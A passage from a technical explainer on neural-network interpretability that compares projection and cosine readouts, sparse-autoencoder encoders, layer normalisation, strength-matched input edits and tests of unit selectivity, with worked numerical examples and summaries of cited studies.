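| Amount of feature 1 present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rectified, threshold 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.90 | 2.50 |
| Divisive normalisation | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Sparse coding | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.94 |

In tests on four image networks, including DINOv2 and CLIP, the matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed activity better than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Its dictionary vectors overlapped more than those of the other SAEs, but those it chose for the same input overlapped less. This is useful for reading a feature, since only features that are present can interfere. Costa and colleagues caution that the method is greedy, so it takes the best single step each time and may miss the best combination.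 They also caution that it may fail when there is a lot of noise.

### Is the orthogonal remainder an error?

A defender of linear readouts would argue that the unit that responds equally to (2, 0) and (2, 6) is working correctly, although it has looked faulty so far. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, a layer's activity h is a sum of many features, and a readout is meant to recover the amount of one of them. On this view, the part of h orthogonal to d₁ is the rest of what the input contains. For example, a text can be in French, concern a contract and end in a question, and the readout for French should not fall because of the other two features.

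This objection is correct if the features are orthogonal. For d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), the vector (2, 6) contains the first feature at 2 and the second at 6. The linear unit correctly reads 2. The normalised unit's response drops from 0.67 to 0.27 although the amount of the first feature hasn't changed, so the supposedly more selective unit gives the misleading reading here. Low match is also normal in such a layer. If 25 orthogonal features are equally active, the match with each is only 0.2, but every readout is still correct.

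Sparse coding agrees with the linear readout in this case. The inhibition between two units is proportional to the overlap of their vectors, so orthogonal features do not inhibit each other, and unit 1 responds with 1.9 to both (2, 0) and (2, 6). Sparse coding thus lowers a unit's response only for additional content that could have produced part of the projection, whereas divisive normalisation lowers it for any additional content. But normalisation preserves the ratios between units, so someone who reads the whole population can still tell that the second feature is three times as strong as the first.

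The objection fails when the directions overlap, because every other feature then adds its own strength times its overlap with d₁ to the readout. With an overlap of 0.6, the second feature at strength 10 adds 6. The orthogonal remainder contributes nothing to the projection, but it contains the evidence needed to correct this error. In the two-feature example, only the second feature contributes to the second component of h, so a value of 8 there means that this feature is present at 10 and adds 6 to the readout on d₁. The coefficient of −0.75 on that component subtracts the 6.

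How much this matters depends on how much the directions overlap. Costa and colleagues note that the linear representation hypothesis requires nearly orthogonal directions, because a linear readout would otherwise be unreliable. Random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small typically overlap by about 0.036, so one unrelated feature would have to be about 28 times as strong as the target to produce the same readout. But small errors from many features add up. The SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on that model had about 36 active latents per token. If 35 other features are active at equal strength and their directions are random, their combined error is typically √(35/768), or about 0.21 of that strength.

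Related features are a greater problem because their directions can be much more similar than random ones. The two latents from Pythia-160m described in the previous section had decoder directions with a cosine of 0.74, so reading along one direction would pick up almost three quarters of what the other latent wrote. A false reading for French is therefore more likely to come from a strong signal for something like Spanish than from the presence of a contract.

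The objection also depends on the remainder consisting of other features that can occur together with the target. That is not true of Hindupur and colleagues' clusters, where a point in a strong cluster belongs to that cluster alone. Its component orthogonal to the neighbouring weak cluster's direction is therefore evidence that it is not in the weak cluster. A unit that decides which of several exclusive categories an input belongs to should use that evidence, but a unit that reports how much of one property is present, whatever else is there, should use the remainder only to correct for overlap.

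## Controlling for strength when a direction is read

A readout w·h multiplies the length of an activity vector h by its match with w. Both factors are easy to compute from any recorded activity, so a researcher can measure how much each contributes to a result. In this section, the stimulus is a layer's activity, which lies in activation space, except in an experiment on brain recordings, where the stimulus lies in input space.

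### Raw, unit-length and norm-only probes

The simplest check is to train three probes on a labelled dataset. One probe receives the raw activity h, another the unit-length vector h/|h|, and the last only the norm |h|. If the direction of h encodes the labelled property, the unit-length probe should be about as accurate as the raw one, and the norm-only probe should be at chance. If the norm-only probe is well above chance, the activity vectors differ in length between classes. Length may then encode the property or depend on something else that differs between the classes, such as the token's position in the text.

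In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) made this comparison on seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters: four Llama models, two Qwen2.5 models and Gemma 2 9B. Their datasets covered truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (CivilComments) and sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB). The table gives percentage accuracies for two of the models, in the order raw / unit-length / norm-only.

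| Dataset | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 |
| SST-2 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 |
| CivilComments | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 |
| IMDB | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes scored within 0.9 percentage points of each other. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, close to chance. Length may matter slightly for TruthfulQA, where all seven norm-only probes scored above 50%, with an average of 54%.

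The near-equality of raw and unit-length probes is stronger evidence if the original lengths varied widely. Aparin and Gaintseva took their concept directions from the last token of each prompt. At that token, three quarters of the way through the network, the standard deviation of |h| was only 6 to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models. If the probes used the same position, dividing by |h| could hardly have changed them. Gemma is the harder test because its standard deviation was 53% of the mean, and its unit-length probes still lost at most 0.9 points. However, Gemma's raw probes were less accurate than those of the other six models on every dataset.

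The study doesn't cover individual scores, which length can inflate even when it has no effect on accuracy. A probe classifies an input as positive when w·h + b > 0, which is the same as

cos θ > −b / (|w| |h|).

If b is zero, the probe makes the same decision about h and h/|h| for every input. For example, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the vectors (0.5, 1) and (5, 10) have the same match of 0.45 and both count as positive, but their readouts are 0.5 and 5. Someone who used the readout to measure a comment's toxicity would rate the second comment ten times as toxic as the first, and comparing accuracies would not show that the difference is due to length alone.

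To check the scores themselves, one can use the fact that a product becomes a sum in logarithms. For positive readouts,

log(w·h) = log|w| + log|h| + log cos θ,

so one can compare the variance of log|h| across inputs with that of log cos θ. Suppose that the match varies by 40% of its mean, independently of length, and that both are roughly log-normal. If lengths vary by 8%, they account for about 4% of the variance in the log readout. If they vary by 53%, as in Gemma, they account for about 60%. A probe could therefore be equally accurate with and without normalisation while most of the variation in its positive scores came from length.

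### Projection and cosine

The next check is to rank the same inputs twice, by the projection w·h and by the cosine w·h/(|w||h|), and to read the top of both lists. Inputs that rank high only by projection have strong activity that matches w poorly, while those that rank high only by cosine have weak activity that matches w well. If a label such as "legal language" fits only one list, the label depends on the measure used.

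The rankings are most likely to differ when the tokens being compared come from different positions. Over all the tokens of a prompt, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the standard deviation of |h| ranged from 100% of its mean in Gemma 2 9B to 479% in Qwen2.5 7B. The first token contributes heavily to this variation, since its vector can be far longer than the rest in the Llama and Qwen models. If it is 100 times as long as the others, a match of 0.01 gives it the same readout as another token with a match of 1. A list of the inputs that most activate a direction can then consist largely of first tokens. Leaving out the first few positions solves much of this problem. Vector lengths also vary much less among tokens the model generates, by 11 to 21% in six of the seven models.

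Length can also bias a comparison between two sets of texts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, wanted to know whether the features they had found responded more to sentences about a concept than to neutral ones. They had a language model describe each feature and write five sentences of each kind. In every sentence, they took the token with the highest score for the feature, then averaged over sentences and computed the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. With projections as scores, this kind of ratio has the form

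Σ |x| cos θₓ / Σ |y| cos φᵧ,

where x runs over the activity for the concept sentences and y over the activity for the neutral ones. The feature's own length cancels, but the lengths of x and y don't. If the match is 0.3 in both sets and the concept sentences happen to produce activity twice as long, the ratio is 2 and the feature seems to detect the concept. With cosines the ratio is 1. Shafran and colleagues therefore used cosines, which also let them compare features from different methods. Over three quarters of their features scored higher on the concept sentences, and differences in length cannot explain this result.

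### What layer normalisation removes

Most language models contain a step that makes a similar division. Their layers communicate through the *residual stream*, a vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. In many models, each block of a layer reads a normalised copy of this vector, while the stream itself stays unnormalised. *RMS normalisation* divides the vector by the root mean square of its d components:

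h̃ = h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d) = √d h/|h|.

The model then multiplies each component by a learned gain gᵢ. If a unit has weights vᵢ, one can absorb the gains into them by setting wᵢ = gᵢvᵢ. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the unit's weighted sum is

w·h̃ = √d |w| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and the unnormalised h. The length of h has gone. *Layer normalisation*, an older variant, also subtracts the mean of the components first, so the same formula holds for the centred vector, and the unit receives nothing of any content along (1, 1, …, 1).

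The gains matter when comparing a unit's weights with other directions in the residual stream. If the gains are g = (10, 1) and the weights are v = (1, 1), the unit effectively reads along their elementwise product, (10, 1), which is 39 degrees from v.

Removing the length makes the readout sensitive to whatever else the vector contains. With d = 4 and w = (1, 0, 0, 0), the activity (3, 0, 0, 0) gives a readout of 2, while (3, 4, 0, 0) gives 1.2, although the first component is the same. Multiplying the second vector by 10 or by 0.01 still gives 1.2. RMS normalisation behaves like the divisive normalisation of the previous section without the constant in the denominator, so it scales weak activity up as well as strong activity down.

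If the unit is a ReLU neuron with bias b, it is active when

cos θ > −b / (√d |w|).

This region is a cone, whereas a ReLU neuron that took h directly as input would be active in a half-space. For d = 4,096, |w| = 1 and b = −6.4, the neuron is active when h is within 84 degrees of w and inactive otherwise, regardless of the strength of h.

A probe trained on the unnormalised residual stream reads vectors at their original length, so its readout can differ from what the next block receives. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 2 along w, and the stream's total length is 20. The projection is 2 and the cosine is 0.1. If later layers add unrelated content until the length is 200, the projection is still 2 but the cosine is 0.01, and a unit that reads the normalised stream receives a tenth of the earlier signal along w. Aparin and Gaintseva found that length grows with depth in the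 models they measured. The projection is therefore the better test of whether a property is still in the stream, but finding what a later neuron receives requires applying the model's own normalisation and gains first.

The stream's length also still affects the model indirectly, because blocks add their outputs to the unnormalised stream. A perpendicular output of length 10 turns a stream of length 20 by 27 degrees, but a stream of length 200 by only 3 degrees.

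### Matching edits on strength

Researchers often name an SAE latent after a concept because its activation changes when they remove that concept from the input. An edit that turns x into x′ changes the response of a linear unit by

w·x′ − w·x = |w| |x′ − x| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and the edit x′ − x. The edit thus has its own strength and its own match. If removing the concept changes the input more than a control edit does, the unit may respond more to the removal even when neither edit has much to do with w.

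Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much this matters using electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of voltages from the scalp. EEG suits the question because a filter can remove one frequency band, and the resulting change in the recording can be measured exactly. They used two networks trained on EEG, CBraMod and REVE, and the image network DINOv3, which received each recording as a picture. For each network and each of three EEG datasets, they trained SAEs with TopK encoders (k = 32) on early, middle and late layers, which gives 27 configurations. They rescaled each layer's activity by a single constant, which leaves the relative lengths of the activity vectors for different inputs unchanged.

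One edit removed the alpha band, 8 to 12 Hz, and the control removed an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. The researchers computed how often each latent was active before and after each edit, and averaged the absolute change over all latents. Their measure R is this average for alpha removal divided by the same average for the control:

R = mean |f(alpha removed) − f(unedited)| / mean |f(control removed) − f(unedited)|,

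where f is the fraction of tokens on which a latent is active. At full strength, R was above 1 in all 27 configurations and averaged 7.33. On its own, this would look like strong evidence that the SAEs had learned something about alpha waves.

But EEG has more power at low frequencies, so removing the alpha band also changed the recordings 3.4 to 8.3 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore matched the two edits for every recording. They defined the size of an edit as

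D = |x − x′|² / |x|²,

left the smaller edit as it was, and replaced the larger one by a blend of the edited and unedited recordings, (1 − λ)x + λx′, with

λ = √(D_smaller / D_larger).

The square root is needed because blending multiplies the change by λ and the squared change by λ². If alpha removal changes a recording eight times as much as the control, λ is 1/8, and the blend removes an eighth of the alpha amplitude.

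Matching reduced the average ratio to 1.42. The researchers also tried two simpler corrections, which leave the edits at full strength and divide each response by a measure of the edit's size.

| Comparison | Average ratio | Configurations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edits at full strength | 7.33 | 27 of 27 |
| Edits matched on D | 1.42 | 19 of 27 |
| Full-strength response divided by length of the change | 1.32 | 17 of 27 |
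| Full-strength response divided by spectral energy removed | 0.28 | 0 of 27 |

Dividing the response by the edit's length suggests a slight preference for alpha, while dividing it by the edit's energy suggests a strong preference for the control band. The results probably differ because energy grows roughly with the square of length. Alpha removal took out 57, 35 and 12 times as much energy as the control on the three datasets, close to the squares of the length ratios 8.3, 6.1 and 3.4. If an edit is six times as long and produces six times the response, dividing by length gives a ratio of 1 and dividing by energy gives about 1/6. Each division assumes a particular relation between edit size and response, and the researchers had established neither. Matching the edits beforehand avoids that assumption but still requires choosing a measure of size. The matched edits here were equal in D but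 not in spectral energy.

The remaining average ratio of 1.42 is modest and varies across configurations. The median is 1.24, and dividing the average response to alpha removal by the average response to the control gives only 1.17. The ratio was above 1 in all nine configurations for REVE, seven of nine for CBraMod, and three of nine for DINOv3. The effect also depends heavily on one dataset, in which people imagined speaking. The nine ratios there are all above 1 and average 1.95, compared with averages of 1.19 and 1.11 on the other two datasets. The typical matched edit made 36% of the full alpha removal on that dataset, but only 12% and 15% on the others. The matched comparison therefore tests a small reduction in alpha more than its removal, and it could miss a latent that responds only when most of the alpha band disappears.

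Resampling the people in the test sets gave an interval of 1.29 to 1.49. These sets contained only 2, 4 and 15 people, so Cao and colleagues treat the interval as describing only those people. Most of the 27 configurations had a single trained SAE, and the configurations share networks and recordings, so they are not independent replications. The experiment used one control band, so it can't show that alpha is special among frequency bands. Because the TopK encoder's latents compete for a fixed number of places, the average change can be large even if no latent consistently tracks alpha.

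A separate test on unedited recordings supports this caution. The researchers selected latents that had responded strongly to full-strength alpha removal and correlated their activation with the share of alpha power in each recording. The correlation averaged −0.07 and was negative in 23 configurations, so these latents are not, on the whole, simple alpha detectors. They are still somewhat related to alpha, since the correlation's absolute value averaged 0.143, compared with 0.101 for equally active control latents.

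No one has yet measured how large the problem is for language models. Someone who deletes a word or swaps a name could match the edits on the number of tokens changed, or on how far they move the activity, |f(x′) − f(x)|, where f now denotes the layer's activity as in the first section. Edits that change the same number of tokens can still move the activity by different amounts, because the network may amplify one of them. Matching on the change in activity removes this difference and so tests the latents alone, whereas matching on tokens tests the network and the SAE together.

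Even a rough control can change a conclusion about a language model. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) trained probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, in eight models, and asked the models mid-conversation to rate themselves on each state from 0 to 9. The question moved the corresponding probe's readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, relative to the start of an ordinary reply. A question in the same format about how long the last answer had been moved the readouts by the same median amount, so the shift is not evidence that the emotional content of the question mattered. Without this control, one might have concluded that a question about happiness changes the model's happiness. The control matched the wording and the token position but not the length of h, so a change in length may account for part of both shifts.

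### Single coordinates of very large variance

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the others. These *massive activations* can ruin a direction before anyone uses it to read anything. In Gemma 3, one coordinate accounts for a large share of the variance.

Martorell and Bianchi ran into this problem when building their probes. For each state, they had the model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad, and took the difference of means. They tested each direction on 40 new texts, 20 for each side, using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average readouts in standard deviations. For the Gemma models, and for one of the four states in Qwen2.5 7B, the raw difference of means failed over whole ranges of layers, where the separation either collapsed or had the wrong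 sign, so that sad texts would score as happier than happy ones.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and carries no information about the state, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and differs by 2 between the groups. With 24 examples in each group, the two averages of the first coordinate typically differ by about 1,000 × √(2/24), or 289, by chance. The difference of means is then (289, 2), which lies 0.4 degrees from the uninformative axis. If the new texts happen to differ by −300 on the first coordinate, their readouts differ by

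289 × (−300) + 2 × 2 ≈ −86,700,

and the sign is wrong. Neighbouring layers can fail together because the residual stream carries the same coordinate from one to the next.

Martorell and Bianchi divided each entry of the difference by that coordinate's variance within the groups. In the example this gives (0.0003, 2), and the readouts differ by 3.9 in the right direction. With this correction, all 32 of their probes separated the new texts correctly, with d between 1.54 and 6.29. They chose each probe's layer on the same texts, so these values are somewhat too favourable. The correction multiplies by the inverse covariance, as in the section on reading a direction, but uses only the diagonal of the covariance, so it also moves the result from a pattern towards a filter.

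A massive coordinate affects the cosine too, because it dominates |h|. For w = (0, 1), the vectors (1000, 2) and (3000, 2) both have a projection of 2, but their cosines with w are 0.002 and 0.0007. Dividing by length makes the readout depend on a coordinate that w ignores. RMS normalisation has the same weakness, since the model applies its learned gains only after the division. A researcher should therefore compute each coordinate's share of the total variance, and of |h|², before training the three probes or comparing cosines. If one coordinate dominates, the analysis is worth repeating without it.

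Equalising the coordinates by default can also do harm. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the last layer of a network, whose weights amplify some directions of the activity much more than others. They generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with two features active at a time and the largest amplification always 100 times the smallest. They then trained SAEs with the unequal amplification either left in or removed. When the features had unit length before the amplification, removing it raised the average cosine between the learned and the true directions from 0.50 to 0.84. When the features had unit length after the amplification, removing it lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.48. Unequal variance alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to equalise the coordinates.

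In three real language models, whose true features are unknown, SAEs trained without the amplification reconstructed the unamplified activity better in all 18 settings, but those trained with it reconstructed the model's output scores better in 17.

### When strength carries the meaning

For some properties, strength is the signal, though all the corrections above treat it as a nuisance. In the first section's example of a moving dot of light, the length of the stimulus vector is the dot's speed, so a neuron that normalised its input perfectly would lose all information about speed.

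In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude, in layers that the researchers compare to those of an onion. Larger networks instead gave each position its own set of directions.

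A simplified version has two positions and two tokens, A and B. Token A adds (1, 0) and token B adds (0, 1), multiplied by 1 in the first position and by 0.1 in the second. A in only the first position gives (1, 0), A in only the second gives (0.1, 0), and A in both gives (1.1, 0). These vectors all point the same way, so dividing each by its length makes them identical and removes the information about where A appeared.

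The three probes can miss this kind of code as well. To find out whether the second token is an A, consider the four full sequences:

| Sequence | Activity | Length | Angle from (1, 0) | Second token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 1.100 | 0° | yes |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 1.005 | 6° | no |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | 1.005 | 84° | yes |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | 1.100 | 90° | no |

The norm-only probe is at chance because each length occurs once with "yes" and once with "no". The four activity vectors lie on a straight line in the order yes, no, yes, no, so a linear probe on the raw vectors can classify at most three correctly. The same is true of the unit-length vectors, which lie in that order on a circle. Yet the activity determines the sequence exactly, and one can recover it by finding the larger component, subtracting that token and looking at what remains. Similar accuracies for the raw and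 unit-length probes, with the norm-only probe at chance, are therefore not good evidence that length is unimportant unless the raw probe is accurate.

### Choosing between projection and cosine

Adding content perpendicular to w lowers a vector's cosine with w but doesn't change its projection onto w. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant multiplies the projection but doesn't change the cosine. Projection is therefore the right measure when perpendicular content should make no difference to the answer, and cosine is right when the vector's overall scale shouldn't matter.

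The projection is the better choice for measuring how much of a property is present regardless of what else the activity contains, with a filter if other features overlap with the direction. The cosine is the better choice when lengths differ for reasons unrelated to the property, as they do between token positions, layers or sets of texts, but only after checking for massive coordinates. The cosine also suits a choice between mutually exclusive categories.

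Sometimes neither change should matter, for instance when a researcher asks whether a text is more French than Spanish. The researcher can then divide one projection by the other, (w₁·h)/(w₂·h). For w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 0), the vectors (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 6) and (20, 10, 60) all give 2. This ratio is unstable when the second projection is close to zero, so it works only where both properties are clearly present. In every other case, a researcher who reports a cosine should also report |h| so that readers can recover the projection up to the fixed factor |w|.

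## Testing whether a unit is selective

A unit is selective for a property if it responds to stimuli that have the property and to few others. Its direction alone does not show whether it is selective, because what it responds to also depends on its threshold, on other units and on the strength of the stimuli. Researchers therefore have to present stimuli and record the unit's responses. The tests in this section mostly use texts and images as inputs, but some also use the length of the activity vector that those inputs produce in a layer.

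No single test is enough. The table lists six, in the order in which a researcher might run them.

| Test | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the strongest examples | What drives the unit hardest | Leaves out moderate responses and misses |
| Sampling the whole response range | Whether weak and strong responses mean the same thing | Leaves out stimuli on which the unit stays silent |
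| Precision and recall on labelled stimuli | False alarms and misses | Both change with the threshold, and precision also with how common the property is |
| Tuning curves on controlled stimuli | How fast the response falls as one property changes | The result holds only for the strength tested |
| Synthesising the most exciting input | The peak of the tuning | The width of the tuning stays unknown |
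| Searching for strong stimuli that do not match | Whether strength alone can drive the unit | A search that finds nothing does not rule such stimuli out |

### Top examples, precision and recall

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100,000 texts, 1,000 of them about sailing. A unit fires on 900 of the sailing texts and 2,700 of the others. Its *precision*, the share of its responses that are to sailing texts, is 900/3,600, or 25%. Its *recall*, the share of sailing texts it fires on, is 900/1,000, or 90%.

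The researcher then raises the threshold to count only strong responses. The unit passes it on 300 texts about sailing and 15 others, so precision is 95% and recall is 30%. People usually name a unit after reading its ten or twenty strongest examples, which all come from these 315 texts. Three quarters of all the texts on which the unit fires, weakly or strongly, have nothing to do with sailing. A list of the ten strongest would typically contain at most one of these unrelated texts, so the researcher would call the unit a sailing detector.

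Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. The unit fires on 2.7% of the texts that are not about sailing. In a test set where half the texts are about sailing, the same unit would have a precision of 97%. Balanced test sets are common because they need fewer labels, but they understate the share of the unit's activations that would be false alarms when the concept is rare.

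*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a larger response than a random text without it, counting ties as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The unit in the example has a high score, about 0.94, even though it is wrong three out of four times when it responds.

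The researcher should then sort the 2,700 false alarms by the length of the activity vector h that the unit reads. Suppose 1,800 of them are among the tenth of all texts with the longest vectors. If length had no influence, the expected number would be about 270. The comparison should also include the 900 correct responses, because long vectors are more likely to exceed any threshold on a projection, even among texts that are about sailing.

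If the 1,800 texts also have a low cosine with the unit's direction, the unit fired on them because the activity was strong. A threshold on the cosine would remove them, and precision would rise to 50% if no correct responses were lost. The other 900 have activity of ordinary strength that matches the direction well, so correcting for strength will not remove them. Either the label is too narrow, for instance because the unit responds to all boats, or the direction overlaps with that of another feature. Reading these 900 texts is the best way to improve the label. The 100 misses are also worth reading, since some may have activity that matches the direction well but is too weak to make the unit fire.

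### Sampling across the response range

Reading examples from every activation level shows where a label stops being accurate. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* for an SAE latent that responds to Arabic script in a one-layer language model. They scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training data overall, and compared the scores with the latent's activation.

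Arabic script made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the latent was active. The share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak response is still evidence of Arabic script, although 75% of the tokens that produce one are something else. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong responses matter most because they change the model's output most. That is a good reason to focus on them when explaining the model's behaviour, but not when using the latent as a detector with a low threshold, which would also count weak responses.

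They call a latent specific if the concept is usually present when the latent is active (high precision), and sensitive if the latent is usually active when the concept is present (high recall). In statistics, *specificity* means the share of stimuli without the concept on which the detector does not activate. The invented unit has a specificity of 97% in that sense, so the word can make a unit with many false alarms sound reliable.

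The Arabic latent also missed some Arabic text. It did not fire on several examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent fired. When the model split a character into two tokens, the latent typically fired only on the second. Bricken and colleagues could find these misses because Arabic script consists of a known set of characters. They chose the latent partly for that reason, and most properties can't be tested this exactly.

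### Looking for misses

One can look for misses without labels by writing new texts similar to those that activate the unit. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated it. They used no written description of the latent, so a bad description could not cause a low score.

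They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's real examples, and rated 79% of the 62 indistinguishable from them. The figure was 83% for texts that did activate the latent, so poor writing explains few of the failures.

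The 82 latents are only 6% of the interpretable ones. Chance also affects the count. With ten texts, a latent that fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. On the other hand, Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing when the original examples were shortened. This removed 79% of the sample at this width, and the remaining latents may be simpler than most. They also found that average sensitivity fell as width increased in all seven types of SAE they tested.

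The test measures recall only for texts like the known examples, including the ten that activated the latent most strongly. For the invented unit, the test would show whether other texts about sailing activate the unit, but it would not reveal the 2,700 false alarms.

A latent can pass all these tests because it responds to a single word that usually accompanies the concept. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how widely the causes of an activation are spread over the text. For a latent's activation z, the influence of an earlier token t is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the vector xₜ that represents it. Dividing by the total gives shares pₜ, and the nonlocality is their entropy:

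pₜ = |∂z/∂xₜ|² / Σₛ |∂z/∂xₛ|², H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

If one token has all the influence, H is 0. If 128 tokens share it equally, H is 7.

Lin and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of latents, with one latent in each pair known to depend on context and the other on particular tokens. The contextual latent had the higher nonlocality in 73 to 84% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84), compared with 50% expected by chance. They then examined latents that other researchers had used against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request so that a model will comply. Most of the effective latents had low nonlocality and marked a position in the text, so they probably did not respond to harmful intent.

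High nonlocality suggests that a latent is abstract but doesn't prove it. A gradient describes only small changes, so a token can have little measured influence even if removing it would stop the latent from activating. Lin and colleagues also found that latents with higher nonlocality tended to be less easily triggered by inserted words (rank correlation −0.46) but to miss somewhat more paraphrases (0.27). One would expect latents that follow meaning to miss fewer paraphrases.

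### Sanity checks for a description

A description such as "responds to pets" predicts which inputs should activate a unit. Researchers score it by comparing labels for the concept with the unit's activations. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such scores with two checks. The first removes half of the concept's labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow, such as "dogs" for a unit that responds to all pets. The second adds labels at random until there are twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad, such as "animals". If the original description was right, a useful score should fall in both cases.

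The invented sailing unit shows how the scores behave. *Accuracy* is the share of texts on which the unit's firing matches the label. *F1* is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The correlation is between firing and the label, each coded as 1 or 0.

| Score | Original labels | Half removed | Number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 25% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 46% |
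| Accuracy | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| F1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Precision rises slightly when the number of labels doubles, because a few false alarms happen to get a label. Removing half the labels barely changes recall and AUROC. Accuracy barely changes in either case, and a unit that never fired would have higher accuracy than this one, at 99%. F1 and correlation fall clearly in both cases.

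Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in real units from image and language models. Precision never fell when they added labels. When they removed labels, recall fell for only 46% of units and AUROC for 53%. (They swap the names precision and recall, because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction.) F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two related scores passed both checks. The other scores failed mainly because of rarity, which matters especially for SAE latents because training pushes them to be active on few inputs.

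The choice of inputs can also make a good score fail. Correlation passes the second check on randomly chosen inputs but fails it when half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the unit most, a common way to save labelling costs. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labelled with it changes about 1% of the labels on the 25 random inputs. That is about one label in every four samples, so most samples are unchanged.

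Cosine similarity has a separate weakness, which is that adding a constant to every activation can change which label matches best. The cosine here compares a unit's activations with a concept's labels across inputs, so it is not the stimulus match. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to the 1% of inputs that contain a concept and with 0 to the rest, which gives a cosine of 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine with the correct labels to 0.20 and raises the cosine with a label that applies to every input from 0.10 to 0.995. The label for every input would then match best, although the unit distinguishes the same inputs as before. Correlation with the correct labels stays at 1 because it subtracts the averages first.

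Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on a network trained on bird photographs in which each unit stands for a known concept. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. The result for cosine fell nearly to zero after they added 1 to all activations. Their table gives a fall from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while their text gives 99.07% to 0.93%. The table's figures are probably right, because they agree with the difference it lists, −0.8542.

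They recommend correlation instead, which also ranked first when they compared the scores on ten sets of units with known concepts. Most of these units were in the last layer of a network, so the ranking may not hold for hidden units. Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, and a high correlation doesn't show whether the errors come from strong stimuli.

### Tuning curves and selectivity indices

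Natural texts and photographs differ in many ways at once. A *tuning curve* isolates one property by plotting the unit's response as that property varies and the others stay fixed. For orientation, the experimenter usually rotates a grating in small steps.

*Circular variance* summarises such a curve. If rₖ is the response to orientation θₖ,

circular variance = 1 − |Σ rₖ e^(2iθₖ)| / Σ rₖ.

An arrow of length rₖ at angle 2θₖ represents the unit's response to a grating at orientation θₖ. The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after half a turn. The length of the arrows' sum divided by the sum of their lengths is 1 if the unit responds to only one orientation and 0 if it responds equally to all. Circular variance is one minus this ratio, and many papers report the ratio itself as an orientation selectivity index.

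A unit's circular variance can change with contrast. Suppose its weighted sums for gratings at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees are 4, 2, 0 and 2. If the unit is linear, its circular variance is 0.5 at every contrast. If it instead responds only by the amount the sum exceeds a threshold of 2, its responses are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and its circular variance is 0, which would suggest perfect selectivity. Doubling the contrast doubles the weighted sums, so the responses become 6, 2, 0 and 2 and the circular variance rises to 0.4, which would suggest only moderate selectivity. A constant background response also changes the circular variance. Adding 2 to each of the linear unit's original responses raises it from 0.5 to 0.75.

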